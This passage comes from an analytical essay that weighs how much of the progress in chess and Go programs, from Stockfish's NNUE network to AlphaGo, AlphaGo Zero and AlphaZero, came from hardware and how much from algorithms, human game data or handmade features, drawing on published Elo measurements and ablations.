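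Grace also compared programs on equal hardware. Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version, and the best program of 2013 that ran on the same number of processors was 256 points stronger. She used these results to question David Levy and Monroe Newborn's claim that an extra ply was worth 200 rating points. They based it on the period from 1978 to 1989, when ratings rose by 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware made possible. Grace found the claim implausible because it assumes that better software contributed nothing in those eleven years.

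She writes, in a summary reprinted in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, that hardware may account for about half of progress in chess. She calls the estimates "very noisy", and they vary widely, as Levy and Newborn's rate and her own figure of 0 to 30 points for a faster processor show.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware a much larger share. They collected ratings and search speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line through 31 of them:

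rating = 1,078 + 242 · log₁₀(computing power),

where computing power is the number of positions searched per second. Each tenfold increase goes with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12 percent to everything else, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

Better software and faster computers arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed is worth b rating points, and better software adds s points every year. Speeds in Thompson and colleagues' data grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year, so a line that relates ratings to speed alone will have a slope of b + s/0.14. The slope would be 242 if b is 242 and software contributes nothing, but also if b is about 100 and software adds 20 points a year. The line fits the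 data equally well either way, so the 88 percent figure doesn't show which is right. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the share of computing power includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

To reduce the problem, they also compared the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in speed. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in speed then fell from 242 rating points to 93, with a standard error of 55. At 93 points, faster computers would have added about 13 points a year and better software about 21, so computers would account for 38 percent of the progress. But the uncertainty ranges from zero to about 200 points, so the chess data are compatible with almost any split. This method may also underestimate the contribution of hardware, because programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

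Positions per second is also a poor measure for comparing programs of different designs, and Stockfish's design changed in 2020.

### A small network replaces the handwritten rules

On August 6, 2020, Stockfish's developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) as an alternative to its handwritten evaluation function. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, programmers first used the idea in shogi. The network takes simple facts about the position and returns a score, which the alpha-beta search uses in the same way as the handwritten function's score.

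Large neural networks are too slow for a program that examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. NNUE avoids most of the work because one move changes little on the board. In the original design, each input stands for one piece on one square, combined with the position of a king. Every input that applies adds its own list of numbers, called weights, to a running total h. A quiet move switches one input off and another on, so the program computes

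h′ = h − w(old square) + w(new square)

instead of adding up about 30 lists again. When a king moves, the program has to rebuild the total for that side. The remaining layers of the network are small enough to compute afresh each time.

The network still made the program slower. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched about half as many positions a second. The chess site Lichess found that searching 2.25 million positions with the network took as long as searching 4 million without it. But Stockfish still gained about 100 Elo points on the same processors. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the complete new release was 130 points stronger than the previous one. On the flat part of Hippke's curve, where doubling the speed added 14 to 35 points, a gain of 100 points is equivalent to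 roughly three to seven doublings.

Stockfish kept using its handwritten rules for a while. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chess Programming Wiki, describes a change later in August 2020 that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. In lopsided positions the handwritten rules were good enough and faster, and combining the two gained another 20 points.

The network replaced handcrafted knowledge with training compute, while search compute per second stayed the same. Stockfish's developers trained it on millions of positions, each scored by a moderate-depth search. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, they used billions of positions scored by Stockfish and billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself (Stockfish's release announcement). In a later announcement, they called Leela's data "essential" for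 training their networks.

The announcements give the number of positions but not the total computation, though the computation used for scoring can be roughly estimated. If scoring each position required searching 10,000 others, scoring a billion would require searching 10 trillion. One processor core examining a million positions a second could do that in about four months, which is little work when many people share it. Leela's scores came from a network already trained on a great deal of self-play, and that training probably took much more computation. Much of the computation behind Stockfish's training was therefore done to train Leela, and a comparison that runs both versions of Stockfish on the same PC leaves it out.

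### Measurements up to 2026

In November 2025, John Kominek published a cleaner measurement than Hippke's of how much different versions of Stockfish gain from extra computation, in the thread *The future of computer chess*. He had five versions search a fixed number of positions per move and repeatedly doubled that number. The games began from shuffled starting positions to exclude opening theory, and he aligned his ratings with CCRL's. The table gives the most rating points each version gained from any single doubling.

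| Version | Evaluation | Largest gain from one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.31 | Handwritten | 100 |
| Stockfish 2.11 | Handwritten | 119 |
| Stockfish 5 | Handwritten | 150 |
| Stockfish 11 | Handwritten | 229 |
| Stockfish 16 | Neural network | 319 |

Newer versions are far stronger than old ones even at only 65,000 positions per move, which a modern PC can search in a fraction of a second, so adaptation to faster hardware cannot explain most of their advantage. They also gain strength faster as they search more positions. Stockfish 16 gained its 319 points at very small numbers of positions, though, and all the curves flatten towards a ceiling that Kominek puts near 4,000 on his scale. Guid and Bratko had found that the better of two programs changed its chosen move less often as it searched deeper, which suggests that it benefits less from extra search. Both results can hold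 if better software gains more from the first doublings in positions searched and reaches the flat part of the curve sooner.

Kominek concluded that better software had added much more strength than faster hardware. His test did not let the programs set their own time for each move. It also did not account for changes in the work per position, which differed by a factor of about two between versions, but that is small compared with the differences he found.

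Chess programs have continued to improve even when compared at equal computer speed. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 over version 18. These gains were measured in matches against the previous version, so they are probably too large. Both releases have a redesigned neural network. On the fastest computers, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average.

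These gains count as software because both versions ran on the same computer, but the developers needed a lot of hardware to produce them. De Man, who argued for software in the dispute about Fruit, said hardware had made the progress possible by letting programmers share ideas over the internet and play enough fast games to find out whether a small change helped. Detecting a gain of two rating points requires a standard error of about one point, which takes tens of thousands of games.

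Kominek describes the network of computers that tests Stockfish as effectively a supercomputer, although most people use the program on laptops and phones. He calls the relation between hardware and software a causal loop and thinks that nobody can fully divide the credit. But part of it could be measured by training a Stockfish network and tuning the search with no more computation than a team could have afforded in 2005, then playing the result against the current version on one PC. The difference in playing strength would be the part of today's "software" contribution that came from computing power used before the game.

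## What did AlphaGo owe to hardware, human games and handmade features?

Deep Blue and Chinook combined alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation function, a design that never worked well in Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Go positions are also harder to evaluate. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair estimate of who is winning, but nobody had found a measure that simple for Go.

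### Monte Carlo programs before AlphaGo

Go programs improved quickly after 2006, when programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search. The programs judged a position by playing rollouts, which are fast, partly random games that continue from that position to the end. By 2015 two commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on the Go server KGS, a strong amateur rank. Top professionals could still beat the best programs after giving them three extra stones at the start, according to a University of Alberta page on computer Go.

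These programs drew their strength from human knowledge as well as search. Their rollouts favoured moves that matched patterns the programmers had either written by hand or weighted using records of human games.

In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) measured how much extra computation helped MoGo, a leading program from French researchers. They played it against a copy that ran twice as many simulations per move.

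| Simulations per move | Score of the copy with twice as many | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gains shrank, as they had in chess. Spreading the work over more computers also helped. Using 32 machines scored 95 percent against a single machine, a gain of about 100 Elo points per doubling. Bourki and colleagues add that the gains are much smaller against people or unrelated programs.

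More search did not fix some of MoGo's mistakes, including mistakes in capturing races that beginners can handle. In a capturing race, two groups of stones surround each other and each side tries to capture the other first. In one test position, Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. MoGo played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations per move but only 58 percent of the time with 30,000. The team then added handwritten code for solving such races. In a position where Black did need to play in the race, the code raised the share of good moves from 32 to 79 percent, but no version with the code won more than half of its full games against the original.

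Large-scale computing power did not close the gap to professionals. In 2008 Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues ran MoGo on the supercomputer Huygens with, by their estimate, 1,000 times Deep Blue's computing power. *On the Parallelization of Monte-Carlo planning* reports that a parallel Monte Carlo program won the first slow game against a professional on a 9 by 9 board. Professionals stayed well ahead on the full board.

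### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind's team kept the tree search and used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes four stages of training.

1. The team trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 28 million positions from games between strong players on KGS. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics processors that also run neural networks.
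2. It trained a much simpler rollout policy on 8 million positions from another server. This policy predicted only 24 percent of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times as fast as the network.
3. It improved a copy of the policy network through self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day on 50 GPUs, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
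4. It had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner. This took a week on 50 GPUs.

The team used self-play for the last stage because there were too few human games. They had only 160,000 from KGS, and a value network trained on those memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When the network was trained on self-play positions, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

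Training all of AlphaGo's networks took about 1,450 GPU-days, and roughly 70 percent of that went into learning from human games. Generating the 30 million self-play games probably added a few hundred more GPU-days.

During a game, the search walked down the tree by choosing the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N counts how often the search has tried it. The policy network therefore directed the early search, and its influence faded as results accumulated. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated a position s in two ways and averaged them:

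V(s) = (1 − λ)·v(s) + λ·z,

where v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout and λ was 0.5. After the search, the program played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games. The version improved through self-play was the stronger player on its own, but the human-trained network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider several promising moves while the self-play network concentrated on one. Self-play contributed through the value network, which learned from games played by a network that had started from human moves.

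### What each component was worth

The team played versions of AlphaGo with different components against one another and older programs. Each version had 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs and 5 seconds per move.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
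| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone had 1,929 points and Zen 1,888. AlphaGo versions without the policy network ranked moves with a simpler pattern-based policy.

Four of these versions fill in the kind of two-by-two table that the Deep Blue and Chinook teams left incomplete. A program with rollouts alone had 1,457 points. Adding the policy network gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433. The networks' contributions overlapped slightly, since their separate gains sum to 1,579. Averaged over both orders of adding them, the policy network accounted for 886 points (62 percent) and the value network for 547 (38 percent).

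This split compares two learned components, each combining several ingredients. The policy network's 886 points came from a general learning algorithm, human game data, three weeks of training compute and enough search compute to run a slow network during play. Nobody tested AlphaGo with any one of those ingredients missing.

The version with only rollouts also doesn't represent the older programs well. It was about 470 points weaker than Crazy Stone, even though Crazy Stone ran on fewer CPUs and no GPUs. Silver, Huang and colleagues write that their rollouts contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of the best existing programs, which probably explains part of the gap. AlphaGo therefore improved less on the best earlier Go program than on its own rollouts-only version.

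Removing rollouts lowered AlphaGo's rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did (474). But *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that as the networks improved, automatic tuning gave the value network more and more weight, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. An ablation measures what a component adds to one version of a program, and a later version may not need it.

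### How much did the handmade features matter?

The input to AlphaGo's policy network had 48 layers, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. Some recorded the positions of the stones and how recently each had been played. Others gave facts that a program would otherwise have to work out, such as how many empty points lay next to a group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a chase across the board) would succeed.

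The policy network predicted 57.0 percent of human moves with all these inputs and 55.7 percent with only the board and the move history. The previous best from other groups was 44.4 percent, so the handmade inputs account for little of the improvement. Even the 1.3-point difference overstates their effect, because the network with all the inputs was also larger. At equal size, with one evaluation per position, the scores were 55.4 and 54.7 percent. The move history mattered much more, since a network without it reached only 47.6 percent.

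A small loss of accuracy can still lose a program many games. When AlphaGo's search used a policy network that saw only the board and the move history, it won 34 percent of games against the version with the full inputs, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. That gap was measured in self-play and would probably be smaller against other opponents. But the test changed only the policy network, so removing the handmade inputs from the value network as well could weaken the program further.

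In matches, AlphaGo used a network that predicted 55.4 percent of expert moves, rather than the one that reached 57.0 percent. The more accurate network averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board, which took more than ten times as long, and inside the search it won only 5 percent of games against the match version. The best design depended on the time and hardware available during play, so the computing power available for search also limited how much AlphaGo could gain from its training.

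The rollouts contained more handmade material than the networks did. A preprint by Silver, Huang and colleagues lists about 110,000 patterns in the rollout policy, more than 90 percent of them small arrangements of stones around a possible move or the move just played. People chose the kinds of pattern, and training on human games set the weights. Stockfish's old evaluation function had a similar mixture of human design and training.

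### Did the extra machines beat Fan Hui?

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs spread across many machines. Silver, Huang and colleagues also rated the program on other amounts of hardware, giving it 2 seconds per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
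| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The first four rows are for a single machine. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, about 4.5 doublings, added 250 points, or about 56 per doubling. That is close to MoGo's gain at its largest number of simulations.

Fan Hui's rating was 2,908. According to the table, the full system was 232 points stronger and would beat him in 79 percent of games, while the single machine was 18 points weaker and would beat him in 47 percent. Over five games, the full system would have a 94 percent chance of winning the match and a 31 percent chance of winning it 5–0. The single machine would have a 45 percent chance of winning the match and a 2 percent chance of winning it 5–0.

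The gap of 232 points rests on the ten games Fan Hui played against AlphaGo, five formal and five faster informal ones, which were the only link between his rating and the programs'. AlphaGo won eight of the ten, and a score of 80 percent corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. But a result from so few games is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. The single machine could therefore have been anywhere from about 250 points weaker than Fan Hui to 230 points stronger.

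A single machine would probably have won the match against Fan Hui, though not by 5–0. Its chances of winning were probably somewhat better than 45 percent, for two reasons. First, the 250-point value of the extra machines comes from games between versions of one program, which tend to exaggerate differences. In direct games, the full system scored 77 percent against the single machine, a lead of only 210 points. Second, the formal games gave each side an hour plus extra time, and extra machines should help less when both versions can search for longer. If the extra machines were worth 150 points against Fan Hui, the single machine would have won a five-game match about 71 percent of the time.

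Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, gave hardware a larger role. He thought Fan Hui might have won some or even all of the games against the single machine, and noted that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. On the published ratings, Fan Hui had only about a 4 percent chance of winning all five games, but Brundage was right that the hardware's share depends heavily on the starting point. AlphaGo's full system was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Extra hardware supplied 250 of those points (21 percent) if we count from the single machine with 8 GPUs, and 959 (79 percent) if we count from one GPU.

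The larger figure is probably misleading. The second GPU added 557 points and the next two added only 112 between them, which suggests that a single GPU could not keep up with the positions sent by 40 search threads. Crazy Stone was written for ordinary processors. If it had gained 60 points per doubling, as MoGo did at its largest size, moving it from 32 CPUs to 1,202 would have added about 310 points. It would still have been about 650 points weaker than the single-machine AlphaGo. So most of AlphaGo's lead came from networks that could use the hardware well, and the same hardware would have helped the older programs much less.

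### Stronger on fewer chips

DeepMind built two stronger versions over the next 15 months. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated all three at 5 seconds per move in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

| Version | Result | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
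| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |

David Silver, who led the project, told an audience in Wuzhen in May 2017 that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones and that Master could give AlphaGo Lee three, as Okun reported. The two improvements were equal in stones, but the second was nearly twice as large in Elo points (1,119 against 595). Silver warned that these stones might not match handicaps between human players.

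AlphaGo Lee used fewer chips than AlphaGo Fan but may not have had less computing power. TPUs evaluate networks faster than the GPUs DeepMind had used, and Chen and colleagues report that switching to TPUs made AlphaGo much stronger, though they give no figure. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records conflicting accounts of the hardware used in the Lee Sedol match, including one that it was about the same as against Fan Hui. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the chips' power consumption falling from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000, but this measures efficiency rather than the amount of computation. The hardware's share of these 595 points is therefore unknown.

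More training compute contributed. DeepMind made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It also trained the new value network on games AlphaGo had played with a fast search, rather than games played by the policy network alone, and repeated this several times so that each round used games by stronger players.

Some of the computation went into tuning settings that people had previously chosen by hand, such as how strongly the search should explore new moves. Chen and colleagues started by testing one setting at a time. Each value took 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. They switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values, and needed only 50 games per test. The new values were very different from the hand-tuned ones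 and added 94 and 103 points in two rounds before the Lee Sedol match. The same method added 129 to 300 points to four versions of the fast players that generated training games. These gains would look like better software in a match on equal hardware, but DeepMind used hundreds of GPUs to find them.

Master used less computation during play than AlphaGo Lee. Silver put it at a tenth as much, which fits the drop from 48 TPUs to 4. Okun reported that Master used a single TPU, which fits less well. At 56 Elo points per doubling of computation, the smaller machine lowered Master's rating by about 200 points, so on equal hardware its lead over AlphaGo Lee would have been about 1,300 points instead of 1,119.

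Handcrafted knowledge cannot explain that rise, because Master used the same handmade features and rollouts as AlphaGo Lee. Human games probably don't explain it either. Master's training began with them, as in the earlier versions, but Silver said in Wuzhen that both of Master's networks had learned from its predecessors' self-play games.

DeepMind tested the changes in network design separately. Master used one network for both moves and evaluations instead of two, and a "residual" design from image recognition, which adds shortcuts between layers so that much deeper networks can learn well. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same games, with one, both or neither of these changes, and put each into the same search. The residual design added more than 600 points and the combined network about 600 more. The total of about 1,200 points is roughly the whole rise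 from AlphaGo Lee to Master after allowing for the smaller machine.

The match is less exact than it looks because the training games came from a later and stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, and the rating differences come from closely related players. DeepMind also changed how it trained Master, using full searches to choose the moves in self-play, and it published no total for Master's training compute. A better general algorithm could explain most of Master's improvement, but it needed many strong self-play games to learn from, and the compute used to produce them can't be inferred from the hardware used for play.

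These three versions all began by imitating people, so we can't tell from them how strong AlphaGo would have been without human games. DeepMind removed the human games, the handmade features and the rollouts all at once in AlphaGo Zero.

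## Did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero replace human knowledge with computing power?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. DeepMind published it in October 2017 and announced AlphaZero two months later. Each played on one machine with four TPUs, a twelfth as many as AlphaGo Lee used. They did far more of their computing in training, so in a simple sense computing power replaced human games. But DeepMind also changed how the program learned, which accounts for a good part of the improvement.

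### How the programs taught themselves

AlphaGo Zero used one network for both the move probabilities p and the value v. The network started from random parameters, so its first games were nonsense. Training then repeated four steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, and records the share of simulations that each move received. These shares form a second set of probabilities, π.
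2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
3. The training process draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over the job of generating games.

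In the third step, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first term is large when the network misjudges the winner. The second is large when it gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third discourages very large parameters, which helps to keep the network from memorising its examples.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives a bad move a 60 percent probability and a good one 10 percent. The search tries the bad move first, reaches positions with low values and turns to other moves, so the good move might end up with 70 percent of the simulations. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 70 percent, and the next search starts from a better guess. The value estimates improve too, because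 they are trained on the results of games between stronger players. Random noise in the search makes the program occasionally examine moves the network underrates.

The original AlphaGo also played against itself, but it used only the policy network, without search. Silver and Hassabis attribute most of AlphaGo Zero's greater power and efficiency to the change of algorithm.

### What people still supplied

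| Ingredient | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human game records | Yes | No | No |
| Handmade features | Yes | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No |
| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network shaped like the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search settings tuned for Go | Yes | Yes | Reused for every game |

AlphaGo Zero dropped even a restriction that all earlier Go programs had used, which stopped a player from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. It kept the rules of Go so that its search could work out the position after each move and score finished games.

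The network's design also contains human knowledge, though less obviously. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, which suits Go because a shape of stones means much the same thing anywhere. It suits chess less well because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still used the same design for Go, chess and shogi. When Silver and colleagues tried a different way of encoding chess and shogi moves, the results were almost identical, though training was slightly slower.

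DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings by automatic tuning, using a network from a preliminary run. It reused them in AlphaZero for chess and shogi, adjusting only the learning-rate schedule and the amount of noise, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

### Learning from people or from itself

To compare self-play with learning from human examples, DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's on games from the KGS server. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, the two networks had learned different things.

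| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the move played | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-taught network was worse at guessing what a professional would play and better at judging who would win.

The comparison with a network trained only on human games favours self-play, because that network had roughly 160,000 games from the KGS server, while AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million by playing itself. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. According to Silver and colleagues, it used the same learning algorithm, search and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by training on human games and kept the handmade features and rollouts. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, and their tournament ratings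 differed by 327.

Human material therefore gave Master no lasting advantage and may have held it back. How much is unclear, because DeepMind published no separate account of Master's training. A footnote in the AlphaZero preprint implies that Master and AlphaGo Zero trained for similar lengths of time, so a large difference in training compute is less likely but still possible.

Human knowledge did save time early in training. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although beginners learn them early and the original AlphaGo had a handmade feature for them.

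### Separating the network's design from its training

The new network design seems to explain most of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's test of four designs, using a residual network and using a combined policy and value network each added about 600 points. All four designs trained on the same 2 million self-play games and had 5 seconds per move, so extra training games or thinking time could not have caused the difference.

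Those gains still came partly from computing power. The residual networks had 39 layers in their main part, compared with 12 in the older networks, so each training step took more arithmetic. Silver and colleagues also attribute part of the combined network's gain to efficiency. One pass through a network replaced two, which could roughly double the number of positions searched. At AlphaGo Fan's 56 points per doubling, that would account for about a tenth of the 600-point gain.

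A longer run gives a rough measure of how much extra training compute helped. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 at the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. That score implies, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least 600 Elo points stronger, which puts its rating at about 4,340 or more. The version trained for 40 days reached 5,185. It played six times as many games and had a network twice as deep, so it used about 12 times the computation and gained at most about 850 points. This figure is approximate because the two results come from different time limits.

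DeepMind also rated the 40-day network without search, with the network playing the move it gave the highest probability. It scored 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program, so search during play added 2,130 points. The network alone almost matched AlphaGo Fan, which scored 3,144 with search on 176 GPUs, and it far outscored the equivalent 2015 network without search, which scored 1,517. Through training, the network had learned much of what the older program had to work out during a game.

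### Less computing in play, more in training

DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero's total training compute, but it can be estimated from DeepMind's other figures. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves a game, that is 3,400 days of continuous play. AlphaZero's published speeds imply that one TPU could run such a search, so the estimate is about 3,400 TPU-days. For AlphaZero, DeepMind published the number of chips and the training time.

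| Program | Chips used in play | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 1,450 GPU-days, plus a few hundred for self-play games |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4 TPUs | 3,400 TPU-days |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 40,000 TPU-days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 TPUs | 1,900 TPU-days |
| AlphaZero, Go | 4 TPUs | 65,000 TPU-days |

The TPU figures cover only generating games, which took nearly all the computation. A TPU evaluates networks faster than the GPUs of 2015, so the increase in computing power from AlphaGo Fan was larger than the difference between the figures.

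The last row shows what one piece of human knowledge might be worth. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its meaning, which turned every training position into eight. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because chess and shogi lack it. After training for 13 days on 5,000 TPUs, with about 19 times as much computation as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, it won 61 percent of its games against that program, a lead of 78 points. Other differences between the programs make this a poor measure of how much computation the symmetry saves, but the result fits the idea that builders can leave out a fact about the game if they use more self-play. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, allows cleaner measurements of this tradeoff.

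In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. The full nine hours of training used 45,000 TPU-hours. A match game at three hours a side uses at most about 13 TPU-hours, so training took as much computation as about 3,400 such games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that separate training runs reached similar strength.

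### Two matches with Stockfish

In the first match, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the match conditions within a day.

Their main complaint was that each program had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, pointed out in a statement, reposted by Pineta in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, that this disabled Stockfish's time management, which spends longer on critical moves. The critics also objected that DeepMind had given Stockfish one gigabyte of memory for its "hash table", which stores analysed positions so that Stockfish need not analyse them again. A programmer calculated in TalkChess' *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* that at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish would overwrite 700 megabytes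 every second. Stockfish also lacked its usual opening book and endgame tables, yet drew almost three quarters of the games, according to Gödel's Lost Letter's *Truth From Zero?* (2017).

In the TalkChess thread *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, a member called Milos estimated that Stockfish lost 20 to 30 Elo points because of the match's time control and 30 or more because the version used was old. He predicted that the latest version, with a good opening book and a normal time control, would at least equal AlphaZero. DeepMind's second match, published in *Science* a year later, tested most of that prediction.

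| | 2017 match | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per side, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Stockfish's endgame tables | None | Up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead | 100 Elo points | 52 Elo points |

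AlphaZero won again in 2018, but its lead fell by half. The drop is too large to be chance, since the 2017 score implies a lead of at least about 65 Elo points and the 2018 score implies one of at most about 61. Better conditions for Stockfish probably account for part of the drop, but the critics' settings can't explain all of it, because longer thinking time also produces more draws and DeepMind had retrained AlphaZero between the matches.

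DeepMind played further matches to answer the other objections. The *Science* paper reports wins against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a variant with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) describes the result against the newer version as virtually identical to that of the main match. With the book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White but still lost the match. In those games AlphaZero chose some opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, which led to additional losses.

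Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, wrote that critics would have found a bad line in any opening book (posts quoted in Chess for All Ages, *AlphaZero Match Conditions*, 2019). DeepMind therefore chose one that Stockfish had generated. Lai also wrote that releasing AlphaZero's code would take a lot of work because the program was tied closely to Google's systems (TalkChess, *Alphazero news*, 2018). DeepMind published detailed pseudocode instead, so outside programmers could build their own versions but could not rerun the match.

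### A thousandth of the positions

In the second match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. (Lai recalled that the earlier figures of 80,000 and 70 million came from the starting position alone.) AlphaZero could compete while examining far fewer positions because its network directed the search towards a few plausible moves and judged each position more accurately than Stockfish's handwritten rules did.

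AlphaZero's search method may also have helped. Alpha-beta search passes a single position's score back to the root, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so their errors partly cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest that this let AlphaZero use a deep network even though such networks sometimes make large errors. Averaging is not essential for using a neural network, however, since Stockfish's alpha-beta search improved with a small one in 2020.

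DeepMind also ran matches in which AlphaZero had less time while Stockfish kept the full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, when it examined about a ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. Stockfish won when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time. The two programs would therefore have been even when Stockfish had between 10 and 30 times as much time, a difference of 3.3 to 4.9 doublings. AlphaZero's lead at full time was 52 Elo points, so each doubling added only about 11 to 16 points. Extra search added little at this level, and a small Elo lead corresponded to a large advantage in computation.

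### No agreed way to equalise the hardware

In both matches, each program ran on the hardware its builders had designed it for. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been extremely slow on ordinary processors. Estimating how much of AlphaZero's win came from better hardware requires deciding how many processor cores equal one TPU, and that depends on the measure used.

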